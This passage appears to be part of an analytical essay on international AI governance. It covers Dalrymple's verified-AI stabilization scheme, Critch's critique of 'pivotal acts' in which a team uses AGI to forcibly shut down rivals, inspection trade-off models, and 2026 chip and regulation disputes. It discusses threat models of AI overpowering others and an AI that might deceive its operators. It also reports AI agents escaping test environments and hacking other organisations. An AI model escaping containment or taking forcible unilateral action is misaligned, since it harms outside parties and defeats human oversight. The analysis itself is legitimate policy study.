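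Suppose that verified AI never fails, that a side that breaks the agreement is sure to win the race, and that ordinary AI causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Keeping the agreement is worth about 0.66 to each side, and breaking it is worth 1 − *a*. If *a* is 50%, breaking it is worth only 0.5, so each side will keep the agreement if it trusts the other to do the same. If *a* is 5%, breaking it is worth 0.95, so each side does better by breaking it. The two options are worth the same when *a* is about 34%.

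This calculation fits Dalrymple's explanation of why he changed his mind. He thinks developers have become good enough at aligning AI that each government now fears its rival's cheating more than its own AI. He also points to a Chinese programme to make the chip-making machines that only ASML can supply. He says that even if the programme fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that a slowdown no longer looks worthwhile to them. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public, because that would let both go on racing. He adds that a serious enough warning could make a wider agreement possible again.

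The first two premises are also in tension. Dalrymple says coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more. If the evidence is strong enough to justify disabling other people's data centres, it ought to persuade many of those people too. If it persuades hardly anyone, the enforcer is relying on its own judgement, as Israel did. A supporter of acting alone can reply that governments might be persuaded and still not stop. In the model above, each side would gain by breaking an agreement even at a 30% risk of catastrophe. But that is mainly an argument for a treaty with penalties, and it doesn't show that one party should impose its will on all the others.

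A proof of safety would have to cover how other governments react to being stopped. Dalrymple wants the world model to be largely agnostic about human decisions, so that the AI does best by interfering with people as little as possible. The verifier would then have to allow for a wide range of responses, including nuclear retaliation. If even one candidate model gives retaliation a probability above the agreed limit, the policy fails verification. Proving that it is safe to disable a nuclear power's data centres therefore looks almost impossible unless the enforcer assumes that the other side would back down, and the enforcer's critics would dispute that assumption.

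Proving that an attack is harmless doesn't help if the attack misses its target. Dalrymple points out that a data centre can sit under a mountain without giving off the telltale signs that a nuclear test does. A state that struck first might find its rival just as well armed, an outcome he compares to the First World War. About one percentage point of his estimate of the remaining risk of catastrophe comes from a military strike of this kind, so he counts one form of unilateral action among the dangers.

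Even if the first three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that whoever has the system should use it. Several groups might believe they have it, and any one of them could act on a mistake. If ten groups each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding the moment had come, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring the groups to agree first would reduce the danger, but it would also let a single group block a necessary action.

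### Critch's objection and the replies

Two months before he proposed pivotal processes, Critch criticised the same argument in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. In their version, the first team to build a safe AGI (an AI with human-level abilities in all areas) should forcibly shut down all other projects. Critch counts methods as forcible even if nobody gets hurt. His examples are hacking rivals to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to break their hardware, using AI-generated media campaigns to get them shut down, and threatening to do any of these things.

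Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI sooner or later. In the second claim, he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Others besides the safe team could stop these projects, so it doesn't follow that the team must do so itself. Long before it had AGI, the team would probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to neutral, influential people who had doubted they were possible, and those people could help bring in regulation.

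The rest of his case is about the harm the intention does before anyone acts on it. A team that plans to attack its rivals will distrust outsiders, who will then stop cooperating with it. As the team grows, its members will doubt that new recruits believe in the mission. If it gets a powerful tool, the team will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can interfere. Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and race harder. Finally, the team would be entrusting an extremely dangerous operation to a new AI that might be deceiving it.

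Verified AI helps only with the last of these problems. A sound proof would give the team much better reason to trust the system, but its rivals would fear a reliable weapon at least as much as an unreliable one. Critch's other predictions are plausible, but he had little direct evidence for them because, to his relief, no leading laboratory seemed to hold the philosophy he was attacking.

One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." In this commenter's view, people who favour a pivotal act aren't committing a fallacy, because they have considered persuading governments and think it will fail. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way of making the United Nations care. Another commenter described the disagreement in terms of two resources, technical ability and political ability, and said that a group with less of one needs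 more of the other. Critch liked this and added that technical ability mostly helps a group to act alone, while political ability mostly helps it to respect other people's consent.

The first commenter is right that Critch doesn't show that persuasion would work, and Dalrymple's recent pessimism about a slowdown supports the objection. But building a verified AI that can safely overpower everyone was also a weak plan in 2022, and nobody has such a system now. There are also options besides a worldwide agreement and acting alone. A third commenter asked Critch why the first safe project couldn't protect people by making society more resilient, for example with vaccines, while other projects continued. ARIA's programme and Dalrymple himself have moved in that direction, and neither has treated the failure of international agreement as a reason for somebody to act without it.

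Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in emergencies, such as electromagnetic pulse devices, but he objects to AI companies planning to build them. The emergencies he mentions include "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". The distinction between governments and companies is reasonable because governments answer to more people and have other ways to respond. But it leaves open which governments may decide that a nation is irresponsible. A commenter on his later post asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected rogue AI in China or Russia. If the system fired without that country's agreement, involving more governments would raise its score in the table by at most a point, unless the Security Council had approved.

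### What a proof would change

A proof could limit the harm that enforcement does to bystanders. If Stuxnet's designers could have proved that it would run only on particular machines, the owners of the other computers it infected would have had less reason to object. In Dalrymple's peaceful example, people may worry that an automated factory is secretly making drones, but engineers could reassure them by proving that it can only make protective masks.

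Proofs could also protect the constrained parties from the kind of leaks Iran fears. A verified monitor in a data centre could report only whether a training run was within the limit, with a proof that it sent out nothing else. It could protect the owner's trade secrets much better than a human inspector, but it would not hide the building from an attacker.

Binding the enforcer with a proof is harder. A verified system could restore a country's access to chips as soon as the country met published conditions, even if officials preferred to keep up the pressure, as American officials did with Iraq in the 1990s. Nuclear enforcers have rarely committed themselves in this way. But officials could still switch the system off or write a new specification, and a proof that the system met the new specification would be just as rigorous.

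Dalrymple concedes a version of this problem. Someone could remove the provision that keeps the world model agnostic about people and add a detailed model of how people respond to language. The verified policy would then probably try to persuade people. He classifies this as misuse and relies on the compute thresholds to prevent it. That may work against everyone except whoever enforces the thresholds. The constrained parties would need some control of their own to bind the enforcer, such as a right to approve any change to the specification.

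They would also need to know that a proof someone else produced describes the system actually in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, might let a government check this. Ammann also writes that a proof's value depends on the parties willing to act on it, and she lists contestability and legitimacy among the questions institutions still have to answer.

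No proof can give the enforcer authority to act. The Osirak raid was about as precise as an air raid could be in 1981. Even if Israel had proved beforehand that nobody would die, the Security Council could still have objected that the raid violated the UN Charter and threatened the safeguards system. Such a proof might have softened the reaction, since governments care about casualties, but it would not have addressed those objections.

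Dalrymple's time limit may matter more to consent than his proofs do. The NPT also began with a fixed term, but later became permanent. Dalrymple's system has a better default, because it would stop unless somebody renewed it. But a coalition could keep renewing it, and would have a respectable reason to do so as long as the danger remained. Unlike the states that the NPT restricts, outsiders would have no say in the extension unless the coalition gave them one.

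A term of decades would give the constrained parties too few chances to object, but a very short term would need too many renewals. With a term of a week, ten years of protection would require about 520 renewals. If each had an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance that all of them would pass would be about 0.5%. The coalition would be tempted to make renewal automatic, which would defeat the purpose of a short term. A term of a year or two, with a vote for the constrained parties, looks like a better compromise, though it could still lapse at a dangerous moment.

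Expiry would also benefit some parties more than others. A monitored data centre could return to normal when the monitor switched off, but a country whose chips the coalition had destroyed would still have none.

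## How constrained states and firms would see it

Even if the people running a stabilization scheme want only to prevent a catastrophe, a government they restrain still has to consider what else they could do to it. To stop a forbidden training run, the enforcer must be able to find the country's data centres, see what they are running and shut them down. With the same abilities, it could study the country's military research, copy its companies' methods, or switch off AI that its banks and armed forces depend on.

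Constrained states would face what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the security dilemma. One state's precautions make another less safe, because the other can see the new capability but can't be sure how its owner will use it. Trust can reduce this fear, as it does for Canada, which is not alarmed by the American nuclear arsenal. But the states that a scheme most needs to restrain are rivals without that trust, and a new government with different aims could inherit the enforcement system. Critch expected rival developers to react with similar fear to a company that planned to shut them down.

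### When a party would accept inspection

A simple model sets out what a constrained party has to weigh. It accepts inspection if

*B − sA > H − dP*

The left side is the value of accepting. B is the benefit of joining, which might include access to chips and the knowledge that rivals are under the same limits. Here s is the chance that disclosed information helps someone attack, and A is the loss from that attack. The right side is the value of refusing and hiding forbidden work. H is the gain from hiding it, d is the chance that others detect it anyway, and P is the penalty if they do.

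With illustrative values of B = 2, A = 20, H = 4, d = 0.5 and P = 10, hiding is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the party accepts only if s is below 0.15. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | The party accepts only if s is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Benefit of joining (B) rises from 2 to 4 | 0.25 |
| Loss from an attack (A) rises from 20 to 40 | 0.075 |
| Gain from hiding (H) rises from 4 to 7 | It never accepts |
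| Chance of detection (d) falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Penalty (P) rises from 10 to 20 | 0.40 |

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a state has no incentive to let anyone monitor it if it expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. That expectation is a particular danger with AI. But two states that each expect to stay in the race might both want the warning that monitoring provides.

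An enforcer that prepares air strikes to raise P will probably raise s as well, so heavier penalties may help less than they appear to in the table. The party has more reason to think that a map of its data centres would help the enforcer bomb them, much as Iran fears that inspection data will help an attacker.

The party must also believe that complying will spare it the penalty. If the enforcer may punish it anyway with probability q, the left side becomes B − sA − qP. With s at 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the party accepts only if q is below 0.2. If q is as high as d, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

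### Why honest states refuse inspectors

The model leaves out the enforcer, which has to learn enough to be satisfied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses both sides together. In the paper's model, an agreement based on inspection needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than that, no agreement is possible. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

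The example shows the same conflict. Suppose the enforcer wants inspections that would catch a cheat 80% of the time. If every ten percentage points of detection add 0.01 to s, then s is 0.08 and the party accepts. If every ten points add 0.03, s is 0.24 and the party refuses. At that rate, it would accept only inspections that catch a cheat less than half the time.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a state that refused access for reasons other than hidden weapons. Iraq mostly obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American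 officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That seems too confident, because American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. But the recordings are good evidence that he feared inspectors might reveal how he was protected.

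A state may also refuse inspection to hide its weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its armaments partly because it had few. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made France doubt a British promise to defend it. A government that has boasted about its AI industry might likewise not want inspectors to discover how many of its chips are idle or broken.

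The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories, so the two sides settled on much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country.

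These cases fit the theory well, though it is hard to judge how dangerous inspection looked to a government without being influenced by whether that government eventually agreed to it.

### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

Daley applies the theory to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Monitoring is helped by the fact that a large training cluster is easy to find, but companies, scientists, spies and soldiers may all use the same cluster. To check one training run, a monitor might look at chip inventories, network traffic and the run itself. From these it could also learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

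A series of innocent-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite pictures and hiring data. A government also has to consider what future AI might infer from data it hands over today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, argues that better monitoring doesn't always make agreements easier, because states can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

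Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors, though inspections were not their only disagreement.

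Several things could lower s besides a monitor that reports only whether a run is within the limit. Developers could do large training runs at sites with no military work. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding hardware to AI chips to act as a trusted third party, so that states could verify each other's compliance without revealing much else.

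The proposed hardware could also enforce rules, and engineers could update it, so a government would again want a say in any changes. China is already suspicious of controls built into American chips. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

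### Libya after disarmament

Governments cite Libya when they argue that disarming is dangerous. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with American and British officials, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that Libya accepted immediate inspection, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004 and signed the Additional Protocol that March. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi with the help of American and NATO air power.

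The model fits Gaddafi's decision to disarm quite well. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought that he probably didn't fear an American invasion but had concluded that he needed Western contracts and markets more than the weapons, so B was large. H was small, since Braut-Hegghammer, in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, describes the nuclear programme as failing, and Anderson Peck, drawing on her research, adds that Gaddafi decided Libya's security didn't require a nuclear weapon.

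The possibility of punishment after compliance also seems to have mattered. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how the United States and Britain put pressure on Libya, finds that Gaddafi resisted from 1998 to 2003 because he lacked credible assurance that he would be spared if he complied, not because the threats were too weak. The risk of being punished anyway had to fall before threats could work.

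By late 2004, according to the Stimson Center, an American research group, Libya was frustrated that the security assurances and weapons it expected as rewards had not arrived and that the United States was lifting sanctions so slowly.

Other governments drew their lesson from the 2011 intervention in Libya, which had given up its nuclear programme. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression", according to Daily NK, a news service that covers the country. The ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, then swallowed it up by force. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear equipment because of "simple and hollow threats", whereas Iran had expanded its nuclear programme every year, according to Critical Threats, an American research project.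 A 2012 study for the Marine Corps University found that many countries drew a similar lesson, that a state without nuclear weapons is more exposed to intervention.

Mark Toner, a US State Department spokesman, said that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its disarmament, Hwang (2011) reported for the South Korean news agency Yonhap in *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*. Toner was right about the cause of the intervention. Gaddafi was violently suppressing an uprising, and the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians (Lafferty, 2020). There is also no good evidence that the attackers relied on anything inspectors had learned, so Libya doesn't show that s was high.

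But North Korea's argument is about deterrence, which the State Department's answer doesn't address. NATO might not have bombed Libya if Libya had had nuclear weapons. An unnamed South Korean, quoted in the New York Times in March 2011 and later by the Council on Foreign Relations, expected a collapsing North Korea to use its weapons as a threat, a problem other governments didn't face with Libya. North Korea's argument is weaker because Libya's programme was failing, and Gaddafi would probably have had no bomb by 2011 even if he had kept it going.

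Governments also didn't always act on the lesson they cited. North Korea had left the NPT and tested a bomb years earlier, so Libya's fate can at most have reinforced a decision it had already made. Iran accepted the limits of the 2015 deal four years after Khamenei's speech, although it kept its enrichment plants and so gave up much less than Libya had.

Libya's case shows that what a state gives up may endanger it, as well as what it reveals, and the model doesn't account for this. A scheme to limit AI would endanger a country in the same way if it stopped the country from developing AI it might need to defend itself. The danger would be greater if the enforcer kept a powerful system of its own.

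### How governments describe AI controls

China publicly supports global rules on AI but objects to unilateral US restrictions on others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise the technology. The same month, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and wider access for developing countries.

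The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips tested how China would respond to actual restrictions. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use chips they couldn't import. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the rule controls certain access above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly what 760 Nvidia H100s provide. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

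Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called US chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked to settle the dispute by consultation.

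These statements are also bargaining moves. China issued them days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), and it uses export controls itself. The statements show which parts of a supplier control China chooses to attack. It complains that the United States decided alone and is interfering in trade between other countries. This doesn't show that China would admit inspectors under a fairer rule.

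Some governments outside the rivalry face restrictions because of where chips might go next, not because they are building dangerous AI themselves. Xinhua reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of illegal diversion through those countries. Brazil and Indonesia had signed the BRICS call for wider access only 16 months earlier. A worldwide compute limit would need the cooperation of such countries, which host data centres, but they have less to gain from joining if its main effect is to keep chips from them.

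### Chemical companies under inspection

A state consents to an arms control treaty on behalf of its companies, then passes laws that require them to keep records and admit inspectors. A company can lobby against the treaty, but only the state can withdraw from it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a good precedent because its inspectors routinely visit private factories. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped negotiators work out the inspections and urged the US Senate to ratify the convention. The association had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

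The industry also obtained protection for its trade secrets. The convention has an annex on confidential information, and during sensitive inspections a plant can cover equipment and switch off computer screens if it shows in other ways that it is complying. American law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. Those rules also make it harder for an international inspector to check an American laboratory's results.

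Negotiators had less success with biological weapons. According to Daley, disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the rest of the building may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Inspecting AI data centres poses the same difficulty. AI companies also have less reason than chemical companies to welcome limits. Hardly any chemical company sold nerve gas, so the ban cost the industry little, whereas a cap on training would restrict the AI industry's main product.

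### AI companies' responses in 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. This power was first tested after AI agents built by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

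OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December and, according to a Bloomberg report, was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during internal testing.

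So far the companies have only had to answer questions, which is a much smaller burden than admitting inspectors or stopping a project. The EU didn't need the United States to consent on their behalf. The companies accepted EU rules by doing business there and could in principle leave, although they would lose a very large market. If the Commission fines them, they can appeal to the EU's courts.

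The US government seems to have used a less formal method. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

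*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies obeyed. It adds that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA then disputed the reports of a pause request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

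In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies neither confirm the request nor announce a pause. They say they promptly told the government what they had found and restricted access to it, and that they are withholding their methods. They also endorse the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They appear more willing to keep results secret than to stop producing them, though a public statement can't show whether either company quietly paused.

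A foreign government would probably not share VandeHei's view that the US government's involvement is smart and proactive, though there is a good case for keeping new ways to break encryption away from criminals. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks into other countries'. To Beijing, a small team working closely with the NSA on code-breaking could easily look like a weapons programme, even if everyone on it only wanted to repair the internet.

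### What would make enforcement look like inspection

Limited disclosure has the best evidence behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their missile treaty after limiting what inspectors could see, and Iraq resisted most at the sites where inspectors could learn most about Saddam's security. There is much weaker evidence that engineers could limit disclosure in the same way for AI. Daley cites work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would work against a determined government.

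Equal rules probably make a treaty easier to accept, although states can accept one without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for every member and has almost universal membership. The NPT's membership is also almost universal, despite lasting resentment of its exemption for five states. If an AI scheme let the enforcer keep a powerful system, countries such as China, which the NPT exempts, would have to tolerate a similar exemption for someone else.

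The record of outside authorisation is mixed. The Security Council approved force in Libya to protect civilians, but the operation turned into regime change. Charles Kupchan, an American foreign policy scholar quoted by Common Dreams (2013), said this left Russia and China feeling deceived and made them unlikely to approve another humanitarian intervention soon. Authorisation will reassure a constrained party only if it limits what the enforcer may do next and someone can stop the enforcer from exceeding those limits.

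Companies in the EU can appeal a regulator's decision in court, and the regulator has to obey a ruling against it. States have no appeal as strong. A state under safeguards can't take the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance to arbitration, and no court can reliably halt an air strike. An AI treaty could let an independent panel review the evidence before any penalty, but if breakout takes hours, the panel might have to review a shutdown afterwards and order compensation if the shutdown was unjustified.

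The case for a right of exit is mostly theoretical. Nearly every state joined the NPT, which has an exit clause, but nobody knows how many would have refused to join without one. North Korea used the clause on its way to a bomb. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a verified AI agreement could last even if members might defect. A defector could restart the race suddenly, but monitoring would make it hard to build a large lead beforehand, so it would have less to gain by leaving. That argument is plausible if the other members can restart their own projects quickly.
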